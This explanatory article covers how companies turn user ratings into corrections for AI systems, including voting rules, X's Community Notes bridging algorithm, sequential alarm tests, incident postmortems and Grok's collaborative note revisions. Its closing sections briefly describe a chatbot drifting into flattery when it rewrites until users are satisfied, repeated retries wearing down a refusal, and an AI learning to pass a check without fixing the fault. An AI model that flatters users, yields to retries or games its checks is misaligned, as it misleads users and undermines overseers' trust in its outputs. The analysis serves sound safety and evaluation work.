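The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the majorities form a cycle. The method drops the narrowest majority, A's over B, and B comes first.

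Thumbs votes don't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how strict people are. If these 23 people give a thumbs-up only to their favourite, B wins with 9, but if they give one to each of their top two, C wins with 19.

A routine step in preparing the data can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before they train the reward model. This replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. In the earlier example with the near-copy, the Copeland rule would put A back in first place.

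Conitzer and colleagues propose asking several people to rank each set of answers, then combining their rankings with a specified rule before training begins. They also discuss giving more weight to experienced raters and building separate systems for groups that want different things. In the Pell Grant case, an assistant that had access to a student's family income could serve both groups, so neither would be outvoted.

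A company that publishes its rule for combining votes still has to decide which rule to use. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless it always follows one person's ranking. Every usable rule therefore fails at least one of these conditions. Publishing the rule at least lets outsiders see which ones it fails and test how much that matters.

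### Bridging

Outsiders have done this with Community Notes on X, because the company publishes both the code and the ratings. Volunteers write notes to add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough. When the programme began in 2021, under the name Birdwatch, a note needed 84% of its raters to call it helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at what was then Twitter, describe the scoring method that replaced this rule. It is a form of *bridging*, which rewards approval from people who usually disagree:

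predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers. The last term raises the predicted rating when the rater's and the note's viewpoints have the same sign, and lowers it when the signs differ. The software has no information about the raters' politics beyond their ratings, so it calculates viewpoints from who tends to rate notes alike.

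The software looks for the values that best predict all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the helpfulness term as on viewpoints (0.15 compared with 0.03). The software therefore attributes a good rating to a shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remainder to the note's helpfulness. Under the basic rule described in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), X publishes a note if its helpfulness is above 0.4 and its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5.

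In this invented example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of 0.5 and 20 have a viewpoint of −0.5. All have a leniency of zero, and the overall mean is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the 80 | 72 (90%) | 56 (70%) |
| "Helpful" ratings from the 20 | 2 (10%) | 14 (70%) |
| Total approval | 74% | 70% |
| Note helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note viewpoint | 0.8 | 0 |
| Published? | No | Yes |

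For note A, the values have to satisfy 0.2 + helpfulness + 0.5 × viewpoint = 0.9 for the larger group, and 0.2 + helpfulness − 0.5 × viewpoint = 0.1 for the smaller one. The solution is a helpfulness of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.8, so the majority's favourite fails both tests. If all 80 had liked it, its helpfulness would still be only 0.35. The 20 count for as much as the 80, because the helpfulness term reflects what a rater halfway between the two groups would think. (The real software also estimates the raters' values and applies the penalties, so its results would differ.)

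In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, the software then removes some raters and recalculates everything. Raters stay in only if at least 66% of their early ratings match the notes' provisional results. Together with a similar test for people who write notes, this removes about half of all raters and ratings. The aim is to exclude people who rate badly, but the test can't distinguish them from people who are often right when most others are wrong.

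The team tested its method on Twitter users who hadn't joined the programme. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, and those who saw notes chosen by the old 84% rule were 22% less likely. Bridging also raised the share of people who found the notes helpful by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, compared with the other methods tested. The team used this survey to choose among several methods, so its results may overstate how well the chosen method works. In a later survey, which used a lower threshold for including notes, the reduction in agreement was about 26%.

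Bridging would have stopped the coding assistant's change, as it stopped note A, if the 40% who lost work usually disagree with the other 60%. But if they are spread evenly across both viewpoints, approval is 60% on each side, and the method treats their losses as ordinary disagreement. The model has only one viewpoint scale, so it mostly picks up the main division among raters. It therefore protects minorities who tend to vote together, and people whose files were overwritten may not vote together.

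A company also can't apply this method directly to private chats. In the 2022 version, a note needed at least 5 ratings and a rater had to have rated at least 10 notes, whereas a chatbot's answer rarely gets more than one vote. Bridging is better suited to outputs that many people see, such as AI-written notes, or to a fixed set of answers that a panel of users rates.

### What the agreement costs

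Most Community Notes never reach the public. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) covers all 1.6 million notes that volunteers submitted between January 2021 and January 2025. X published 8.3% of them, after an average of 26 hours, while 87.7% were still labeled "needs more ratings". Only 13.55% of the posts with at least one submitted note ever had one published. The post with the most notes was Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot, and none of its 90 notes were shown.

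In a study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, the average delay was 15 hours, by which point a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. In November 2025, after criticism of such delays, X announced a trial of a new way of combining ratings, according to a submission in *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

Many notes are poor, and some only argue that the post doesn't need a note, so the 8.3% figure doesn't mean that bridging rejects 11 good notes for each one it accepts. To try to separate good notes from bad, Truong and colleagues ran X's code on simulated ratings of notes whose true helpfulness they had set. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, 1.3% of the helpful notes went unpublished. When raters were still honest but ratings were about as sparse as on X, over 40% of the helpful notes went unpublished. The two simulations also differed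 in other ways, but a shortage of ratings evidently accounts for much of the loss.

A few people submit a disproportionate share of ratings. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which covers ratings from 2021 to 2025, finds that these raters are selective about what they rate and much more politically polarised than other contributors. This makes agreement across viewpoints harder to reach.

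### Minorities who are right

Critics object that a rule based on consensus silences people who are right but outnumbered. If one side's raters refuse to accept a fact, a note that states it probably won't be published, however good its sources. Mohammadi and colleagues review research that supports this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X never showed users 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Another study found that the more divisive the subject, the less likely an accurate note was to be published. Organised groups can add to the problem by voting down notes they dislike.

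Wojcik and colleagues deliberately chose to miss some good notes rather than publish bad ones, which could harm the community and the company's reputation. Votes alone can't distinguish a minority that is right from one that is wrong, so a lower threshold for publishing would let through more notes from both.

Bridging can also help a minority more than a simple count does, though the minority still has to persuade some of the majority. If 18 of the 20 raters in the smaller group and 36 of the 80 in the larger one find a note helpful, its total approval is 54%. That is well below note A's 74%, and the note would have failed the old 84% rule. Under bridging, its helpfulness is 0.475 and its viewpoint is −0.45, so X would publish it.

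The objection is strongest where doing nothing is harmful. A false post stays up uncorrected when Community Notes raters can't agree, but a company whose users disagree about the coding assistant can keep the assistant's old behaviour of asking before it edits anything. Bridging is therefore a better test for introducing a new behaviour than for fixing a fault. A company that required agreement across viewpoints before fixing anything would let each group of users veto the other's complaints.

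Some complaints don't need a vote, because the company can check whether they are true. If one baker in a hundred reports that a recipe has ten times too much salt, the company should check the arithmetic before asking the other 99.

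## When should votes set off a correction?

A fixed count of thumbs-down votes mostly measures how busy a product is. Suppose users of a chatbot that is working well give a thumbs-down in 0.1% of conversations, and the company investigates whenever the count reaches ten. That takes about 14 minutes with a million conversations a day, and five days with 2,000.

Using a rate instead adjusts for traffic but not for chance. Suppose both companies act when the daily thumbs-down rate reaches 0.2%, twice the baseline. The large company then needs 2,000 thumbs-down instead of the usual 1,000. Chance would practically never produce that many, but a real fault that raised the count to 1,500 wouldn't trigger action. The small company needs only four thumbs-down instead of the usual two, which happens by chance on about 14% of days, or roughly once a week.

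The threshold therefore has to depend on the number of conversations. If there are n conversations and the baseline rate is p, a common rule is to act when the count exceeds

np + 3√(np)

This is 1,095 thumbs-down for the large product, a rise of less than 10%, and seven for the small one, 3.5 times the usual number. A company that gets two thumbs-down a day can't detect a moderate fault overnight with any rule, so it has to add up votes over weeks or read what users write.

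The formula assumes that votes are independent. Real counts vary more than it predicts, because an outage or a viral complaint affects many users at once. The company should therefore base its margin on how much its past counts have varied. It also needs a baseline that doesn't move with the fault. If it compares each week only with the week before, a rise of 2% a week will never look alarming, even though the rate nearly triples in a year.

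### Why daily checks multiply false alarms

The stated false-alarm rate of a standard statistical test, often 5%, applies to a single check at a time chosen in advance, but a company with a live dashboard checks every day. If it tests each day's votes separately, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing the running total lowers this chance, because successive totals share most of their votes, but it still reaches about 19% after 10 checks and 32% after 50, and approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

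*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a paper on monitoring language models that answer from retrieved documents, points out that operators repeatedly check a deployed system and also change it. A guarantee designed for one planned check doesn't hold when operators check repeatedly. With a *sequential test*, the company can check after every new report without raising the false-alarm rate above the stated level.

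One way to build such a test is to place imaginary bets. As *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains, the tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing is wrong. If no bet is favourable when that hypothesis is true, and the wealth can't go below zero, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. To keep the false-alarm rate to at most 5%, the tester raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20. Similarly, a gambler at a fair casino has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20, however long they play and however often they check their winnings.

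### Betting on who complains

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues apply this idea to reports from the public. They test whether a group's share of the reports exceeds β times its share of users, where β is a number above 1 that the administrator chooses. A group can be users who share a language, an age band or a product batch. For a chatbot, it could be everyone whose request went to a particular set of servers.

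After each report, the tester updates the logarithm of the wealth, ω, which starts at 0:

new ω = old ω + ln(1 + λ(x − βμ))

Here μ is the group's share of users, and x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it didn't. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1. The tester has to fix it before seeing the next report, and the method adjusts it automatically in the light of earlier ones. The alarm for a group sounds when its ω reaches

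ln(number of groups / α)

Suppose a chatbot runs on ten sets of servers, each with 10% of the traffic, and the company chooses β = 1.5 and α = 5%. With λ at its maximum of 1, a thumbs-down from a given set multiplies the wealth by 1.85, and one from any other set multiplies it by 0.85. The gains and losses cancel on average if the set sends exactly 15% of the thumbs-down. If a fault makes that set's users vote down six times as often as other users, the set sends 40% of the thumbs-down, and the alarm sounds after about 36 thumbs-down from all sets combined. If they vote down only three times as often, it sounds after about 166.

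Watching more groups raises the alarm level only a little, because the level grows with the logarithm of their number. A company that watched just the one faulty set would need about 20 reports instead of 36, and one that watched 100 overlapping groups would need about 51. Traffic has a far larger effect on how soon the alarm goes off. With the earlier baseline of 0.1%, the 36 reports would arrive in about 35 minutes at a million conversations a day, and in 12 days at 2,000.

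The test depends on who complains, not on how many people do, so it misses a fault that affects all ten sets equally and leaves their shares unchanged. A company can partly avoid this by first releasing a new version to a tenth of its users, who then form their own group. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test also tends to flag the larger one first, so speakers of a rare language would wait longer for help than speakers of a common one with the same problem.

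### From an alarm to a rate of harm

An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among the reports. To conclude that the group gets worse answers, the company needs an upper bound on how much the group over-reports, like the 25% in the earlier Spanish-speaker example. It can also use that bound to choose β. If the company won't tolerate a group having 1.4 times the average risk, it should set β to 1.4 × 1.25 = 1.75.

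Dai and colleagues offer a second reading, which gives the share of a group's experiences that were bad:

share that were bad ≥ (β − f) / (t − f)

In this formula, t is how often the group reports bad experiences and f is how often it reports good ones, both as multiples of the average reporting rate. With β = 1.5, t = 2 and f = 1, at least half of the group's experiences were bad. If t were 6, the same alarm would imply only that at least 10% were bad. Estimating the share of bad experiences this way therefore requires decent evidence about the group's reporting habits, which can't come from the reports themselves.

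To see how fast the method works, the researchers ran it on past reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS, the American vaccine database, and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β = 2 and α = 10%, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021. A stricter β of 3 delayed the alarm only until the 80th report, on April 5. The researchers also shuffled the reports into 100 random orders. In about 80 of those orders, the test flagged at least one group by the 100th report.

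This was a favourable case because the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and later studies had confirmed that young men were most at risk. They also had to estimate the number of vaccinated people in each group by multiplying the figures for age by those for sex.

A test on American mortgage data was harder. The researchers took about 183,000 people whom three large lenders had refused a loan and simulated complaints from them. They then searched 115 groups for those that lenders had refused unusually often despite healthy finances. The table shows the average results when everyone who was refused complained.

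| β | Reports before the first alarm | Flagged group's risk compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 519 | 1.65 times |
| 1.4 | 1,073 | 1.72 times |
| 1.6 | 2,714 | 1.75 times |
| 1.8 | 9,977 | 1.89 times |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the wait 19 times as long, and the group the test found was only slightly worse off. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it if alarms come quickly, to learn how serious the problem is. The test's guarantee still holds when it is run again with a higher β.

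### Alarms for a product that keeps changing

A betting test that has run for a year on a healthy product can be slow to detect a new fault, because it has adapted to a long run of uneventful reports. The company can restart the test with every release, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With 50 releases a year and α at 5%, the company should expect up to 2.5 false alarms a year. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* instead proposes using a single test for the whole deployment to check the claim that every version's error rate stays within a set allowance.

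Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends adapting methods that factories have long used for a similar problem to deployed AI. One method, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps a running tally of excess faults. Suppose a product normally gets 10 thumbs-down a day. Each day the company adds the day's count minus 12 to the tally, resets the tally to zero if it goes negative, and investigates when it reaches 20. A fault that raises the count to 17 adds 5 a day and triggers an investigation after four days. One bad day with 25 thumbs-down adds 13, and the tally then falls by about 2 a day. If votes are independent, false alarms come more than three years apart on average.

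Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The tally keeps false alarms far apart, which suits a product that will run for years, but unlike the betting test, it doesn't limit the chance of ever raising one. Xie suggests monitoring human corrections or refusals as well as errors. Xie also lists responses to an alarm, ranging from an audit to suspending one feature.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by researchers at Cisco, proposes three alarms. The first compares the mix of topics in the latest batch of conversations with the previous mix, and sorts the conversations into new topics if a measure of the difference exceeds 0.05. The second looks for a change in quality within a topic. It calculates the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the votes are if quality changed between two periods than if it stayed the same, and sends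 an alert if this ratio is above 10. The third responds to a sustained rise in conversations that fit no topic.

Only the second alarm directly concerns user satisfaction, and it takes a large change or many votes to trigger it. If all rates are equally likely beforehand, a topic that goes from 10 thumbs-down in 100 votes to 20 in 100 has a Bayes factor of about 0.9, so doubling the rate triggers no alert. A rise to 30 in 100 gives a factor of about 80. The researchers also suggest flagging any topic whose estimated quality is below 70%, provided the 95% interval is less than 10 points wide. The interval for the whole product was 34 points wide in their simulation, so this rule would probably flag very little. They leave testing the alarms on live traffic to future work and advise each company to set the alarm levels by how many false alarms it can accept.

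### Separate levels for on and off

A correction that a company can reverse needs a separate threshold for reversing it. Suppose a chatbot maker suspends a feature when 15% or more of the votes on it are negative and restores it when the rate drops below 15%. If the true rate is 15% and the company counts 100 votes a week, the feature will go on and off every few weeks by chance. If the company restores the feature only when the rate falls below 10%, it will be restored by chance in about one week in 18. Engineers call this gap *hysteresis*, and thermostats use it for the same reason. The company also has to keep the suspended feature running for a small random group of users so that it still has votes to count.

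Community Notes on X has a narrow gap of this kind. In X's published code, a note earns "helpful" status at a score of 0.40 and loses it only below 0.39. Even so, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on posts about health or politics, or on posts by influential accounts.

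Chance explains only part of why notes disappear, because displaying a note changes how people vote on it. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumped once a note was displayed. Raters who shared the writer's viewpoint became more supportive, while those with the opposite viewpoint voted it down more. The analysis suggests that the opponents' votes contributed substantially to the disappearances.

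A wider gap would protect more notes from this reaction, but it would keep bad notes on display for longer. An AI company could face a similar reaction after a rollback, when people who disliked the new version stop complaining and people who liked it start. If the same threshold applies to both versions, the company could switch back and forth between them.

### What should a false alarm be allowed to cost?

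A company can use statistics to work out how often a threshold will fail, but not to decide which failures to accept. Suppose again that a healthy product gets 10% thumbs-down and a faulty one gets 20%, and that the company looks at 100 votes each week and one week in 50 is faulty.

| Threshold | Healthy weeks with a false alarm | Faulty weeks missed | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 thumbs-down | 7% | 8% | 21% |
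| 20 thumbs-down | 0.2% | 46% | 85% |

At the lower threshold, about four in five alarms are false, but that threshold still results in less harm overall if a miss is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

The right threshold also depends on the action. If F is the loss from acting when nothing is wrong and M is the loss from not acting when something is, the company should act when the probability of a fault is above F / (F + M). Suppose a missed fault does harm equivalent to losing 50 hours of work. Reading a sample of conversations takes 2 hours, so it is worthwhile above a 4% probability of a fault. A needless rollback wastes 30 hours, so it requires a probability above 38%. Fifteen thumbs-down therefore justify reading some conversations, and 20 justify a rollback.

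This scheme misses harms that are rare and severe. Suppose one conversation in a million contains advice that could kill someone, and 1% of the people who receive it give it a thumbs-down. At a million conversations a day, the company gets one such vote every 100 days, along with some 100,000 thumbs-downs about other things. No count or rate will pick it out, and more people would be harmed while the company waited for a pattern.

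For harms like this, a single report has to be enough to trigger a review. Software can search rated conversations for topics such as medicine doses or self-harm and send the matches to a person, who checks whether the answer was dangerous. One report is too little evidence for a rollback, but it justifies half an hour of reading. The company can also learn from such reviews what to count. In the vaccine case, the first suspicions came from doctors' published accounts of individual patients. Without them, nobody would have known to run a test on reports of myocarditis in particular.

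### When users noticed first

A company that has no good way to test complaints can be slow to act on them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the faults in its service in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. From August 5, the first bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Some users complained that month, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the early reports from the normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

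By then, two more bugs had appeared. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make a model discard the most likely next word. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the original bug much worse, and two days later it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints spiked on the day of the change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4, 30 days after the original bug appeared, and finished releasing the fix on September 18.

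The early complaints may have looked like noise because so few requests were misrouted. For a rough calculation, suppose Sonnet 4 had a million conversations and 1,000 thumbs-down a day, and users sent to the wrong servers voted down three times as often as others. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the company would get 16 extra thumbs-down a day, while chance alone moves the daily total by about 32. The excess would take about five weeks to stand out. With 16% misrouted, there would be 320 extra a day, which would be obvious on the first day.

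Sorting the same votes by server would have exposed the fault much sooner. The wrong servers would have produced 24 thumbs-down a day instead of the expected 8, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. But Anthropic had no clear way to link online complaints to recent infrastructure changes. The complaints also seemed to contradict one another, because the bugs had different symptoms on different platforms. Someone who had reached the wrong server was likely to reach it again with the next message, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

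Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. In *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status updates, the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find and isolate the bugs.

OpenAI had a less clear-cut case that autumn with Codex, its programming tool. Tibo (2025) explains in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that public complaints grew after a new model came out in September, although neither the team's own use nor its main product statistics showed a problem. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware that produced the answer. It also encouraged people to use the command, to get enough reports to spot anomalies on any single cluster of machines. Soon the team was sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

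The engineers found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug made the model switch languages in mid-sentence. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions, too few to change an overall rating much, but it was easy to recognise from a written description. It is hard to say whether the original alarm was false, because the team couldn't confirm the general decline described in the complaints, but the complaints did lead to real repairs.

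After its earlier bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Less than six months later, in March 2026, the complaints about Claude Code described earlier began. Anthropic traced some of them to a bug, released on March 26, that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared the model's old reasoning once, but it cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind what it was doing. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

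The delay did harm that a count of thumbs-down doesn't measure. Executives first attributed the problems to deliberate changes the company had announced (Fortune, 2026), and published the full explanation only later. Some users felt "gaslit" by the first response, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic credits the diagnosis to people who sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific examples engineers could reproduce. The investigation they prompted also uncovered the harmful line in the system prompt, which several weeks of internal testing had missed.

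## What happens when low ratings make an AI redo its output?

A rerun replaces one output and leaves the rest of the product unchanged, so companies can automate it with little risk. The best-documented example is Collaborative Notes, which X began testing on February 5, 2026. It is part of Community Notes, the programme that uses bridging to decide which volunteer fact-checks to show. X's language model Grok drafts a collaborative note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. Keith Coleman, who oversees Community Notes, said X might offer the same process to other AI note writers if it worked well, according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026).

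De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, describe the steps:

1. An experienced contributor requests a note on a post. At launch, only "top writers" could do this, meaning people with a writing score of at least 10, which is roughly their helpful notes minus their unhelpful ones. X later lowered the requirement to 5.
2. Grok reads the post, the comments, any images or video and any existing notes, then writes a draft.
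3. Automatic checks reject drafts that are not in English, contain spam, have an unusual style or get a low accuracy estimate from a language model. After a failure, Grok tries again up to ten times before it gives up.
4. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The scoring software needs at least five ratings before it can run.
5. The system considers a new version. It checks whether the story has changed, which suggestions deserve to go in, and whether the revision would differ meaningfully from the old note. It replaces notes rated unhelpful fairly readily but sets a very high bar for changing helpful ones, unless they turn out to be inaccurate.
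6. The note's status locks after two weeks without a change.

Each new version counts as a separate note and starts without votes. De and colleagues at the University of Washington collected every collaborative note up to May 5, 2026. They found 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts, with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

### Which suggestions did Grok use?

About 40% of the suggestions challenged a claim in the note. Another 21% concerned the programme's rules or whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Smaller shares criticised the sources (7%), gave a personal opinion (7%), objected to AI writing notes (5%) or asked for changes in wording (4%).

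Grok adopted 37.7% of the criticisms of sources and 31.3% of the changes in wording, but only 1.2% of the opinions and 4% of the objections to AI. One contributor, for example, wrote "Delete the note. Stop doing AI notes", which didn't suggest any revision. Grok adopted suggestions more often when they were specific or had checkable details, though nearly half of all suggestions had no such details. De and colleagues measured adoption by having Grok compare each suggestion with the next version of the note, using X's own instructions. The instructions say to answer "no" if in doubt, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

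### Did the notes get better?

On average, both the last and the best version of a note had significantly higher helpfulness scores than the first, although the scores of individual notes often went up and down along the way. Notes with seven or more versions gained more than notes with two or three.

Outputs picked for their low scores tend to score higher on a second try by chance alone, which is called *regression to the mean*. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 product summaries, each of which 70% of readers would like. Each summary gets ten votes, and the company has the AI rewrite those with five thumbs-up or fewer. About 150 summaries will score that low by chance, with an average approval of 46%. If the new versions are just as good as the old ones, their approval will average 70%, an apparent gain of 24 points. Even if rewriting lowered the summaries' true approval to 60%, the company would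 see a gain of 14 points.

If quality doesn't change between versions, the expected change in score is

(1 − ρ) × (average score − first score)

Here ρ is the *reliability* of the scores, the share of their variation that comes from real differences in quality. In the example, every summary is equally good, so ρ is 0 and the whole shortfall disappears on the second try. If the votes measured quality perfectly, ρ would be 1 and the shortfall would stay the same.

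De and colleagues analysed 285 revisions in which Grok had used at least one suggestion and both versions had a score. Each extra point in the first version's score was associated with 0.67 points less improvement. They infer that weaker notes have more room to improve. But the formula gives the same figure if revision had no effect and ρ was 0.33. A ρ that low is plausible because many of these notes had only a few ratings.

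The highest-scoring version is an even less reliable guide, because we know which one it is only after seeing the scores. If five versions are equally good and chance moves their scores by 0.1 (one standard deviation), the highest score will be, on average, about 0.12 above the first version's.

Comparisons between different kinds of suggestion are more reliable, because the analysis adjusts for the first version's score. Revisions that adopted a challenge to a claim gained 0.085 more than those that didn't, and revisions that adopted a change in wording gained 0.081 more. These gains are useful, since a note needs a score of about 0.40 to appear in public. Criticisms of sources, which Grok adopted most often, had no clear effect on the score. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller gains. However, every revision in the analysis used a suggestion, so the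 analysis can't show whether using suggestions works better than ignoring them. It also covers only 285 of the roughly 8,500 revisions that Grok made, or about 3%.

A rerun can improve an answer by chance, without any information about what was wrong with the first one. If a chatbot scales a recipe correctly four times out of five and a baker rejects one of its failures, asking again will produce a correct recipe 80% of the time, even though her vote only identified which answer to replace. If the chatbot makes the same mistake every time, asking again won't help unless she explains what is wrong.

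### Why so few collaborative notes reached the public

Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of notes written by people. Even if the 1.8% is a share of note versions, and every successful version was on a different post, at most 3.3% of the posts got a helpful collaborative note.

The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of ratings. Half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer, even counting everyone who rated any version. The median was 12 for other AI-written notes and 23 for human ones. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that in practice a note needs at least ten ratings to become "helpful" but only five to become "not helpful". At least half of the collaborative notes therefore had too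 few raters to become "helpful", however well Grok revised them.

Revising a note can make the shortage worse. Suppose a post attracts 24 raters, each of whom votes once. A single version would get all 24 ratings, but three successive versions would get eight each, and none would reach ten. Some raters do come back, but only 40.9% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, and 21.7% rated the fifth.

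The scoring method puts new versions at a further disadvantage. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that it pulls every note's score towards zero, and that the pull has more effect on notes with few ratings. As a simplified illustration, suppose the pull is equivalent to adding two and a half ratings of zero to each note. A note that would score 0.50 with unlimited ratings would then score 0.33 after five ratings and 0.40 after ten.

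The same pull toward zero makes bad revisions look like improvements. A note that should score −0.50 scores −0.44 after 20 ratings, while an equally bad replacement scores −0.33 after five. The score rises by 0.11 only because the replacement has fewer ratings.

Collaborative notes also attract more active raters with more polarised viewpoints. These raters had submitted 936 ratings each on average, compared with 252 for people who rated other notes. More than three quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note, perhaps because the posts were obscure or hard to check. Because both the raters and the posts were different, the low success rate doesn't show that revising a note reduces its chances of success.

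### How other AI note writers compare

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI accounts that write notes on their own. Volunteers rate these notes but don't work on drafts with the AI. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, by Spence Purnell, covers the first seven months, when 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes.

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
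| Shown to the public | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Helpful, among notes that got a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings spent per note shown | 304 | 908 |

AI authorship alone therefore can't explain why collaborative notes do badly. Each helpful one took between 600 and 1,100 pieces of feedback, depending on whether the 1.8% is a share of versions or of posts.

The comparison with people overstates how well AI does. AI accounts can only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas almost 18% of human notes said the post wasn't misleading. AI developers can also choose posts where a note is most likely to succeed.

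R Street Institute estimates that 7,040 AI notes lacked only ratings, and that 6,193 of them would have been rated helpful if enough people had rated them. To make this estimate, it applied each writer's past success rate to notes that never got a verdict. But volunteers choose what to rate, and they may well have skipped many of these notes because they found them unhelpful, in which case the estimate is too high.

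### When the wording isn't the problem

A rerun can fix the problem behind a bad rating only if the fault is in the output itself, rather than in the decision to produce one. In the R Street data, 50.6% of the unhelpful ratings on AI notes came from raters who said that the post didn't need a note. In one case, an AI correctly stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had discussed there. Better sources or clearer wording wouldn't have helped. The right correction was to delete the note, which a system that only rewrites can't do.

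X's main AI note writer, the Community Writer, checks the ratings on its notes every 60 seconds and deletes any note that looks unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. Deleting notes early saves volunteers' time, though a decision based on three ratings will sometimes be wrong.

In other cases, raters disagree about the facts. DiResta's *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, which began with screenshots of changing vote totals on the Associated Press website. People and AI accounts submitted notes, but none got enough agreement to appear. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the monitoring company NewsGuard found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about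 the US midterm elections. Rewriting a note might persuade some of the doubters, but it might also win them over by leaving out the fact they object to.

A user may dislike a chatbot's answer because it is an unwelcome truth or a justified refusal. If the chatbot keeps rewriting it until the user is satisfied, it is likely to end with flattery or a harmful answer.

### Retrying until a check passes

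Repeated attempts also weaken any check that decides when to stop. Suppose an automatic check wrongly passes 10% of drafts that misunderstand the post. If Grok misunderstands a particular post every time, and the check makes its mistakes independently, the chance that at least one of ten drafts gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Similarly, a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time has a 65% chance of complying at least once in ten tries.

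Retries also help good drafts pass, so the important measure is the share of published notes that are bad. Suppose the AI understands 80 out of 100 posts and always misunderstands the other 20. Suppose also that the check passes 90% of its good drafts and 10% of its bad ones.

| | Good notes published | Bad notes published | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 72 | 2 | 3% |
| Up to ten tries | 80 | 13 | 14% |

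The extra attempts add 8 good notes and 11 bad ones. Almost all the good drafts pass within the first two tries, so most later tries go to posts the AI doesn't understand. In this example, the AI would produce 79 good notes and 4 bad ones if it were limited to two tries.

The calculation assumes that the check's mistakes are independent. If the check cannot detect one kind of error, that error will pass the first time, and retries make no difference. The result could be worse than 65% if the AI sees why each draft failed, because it can learn to satisfy the check without fixing the fault.

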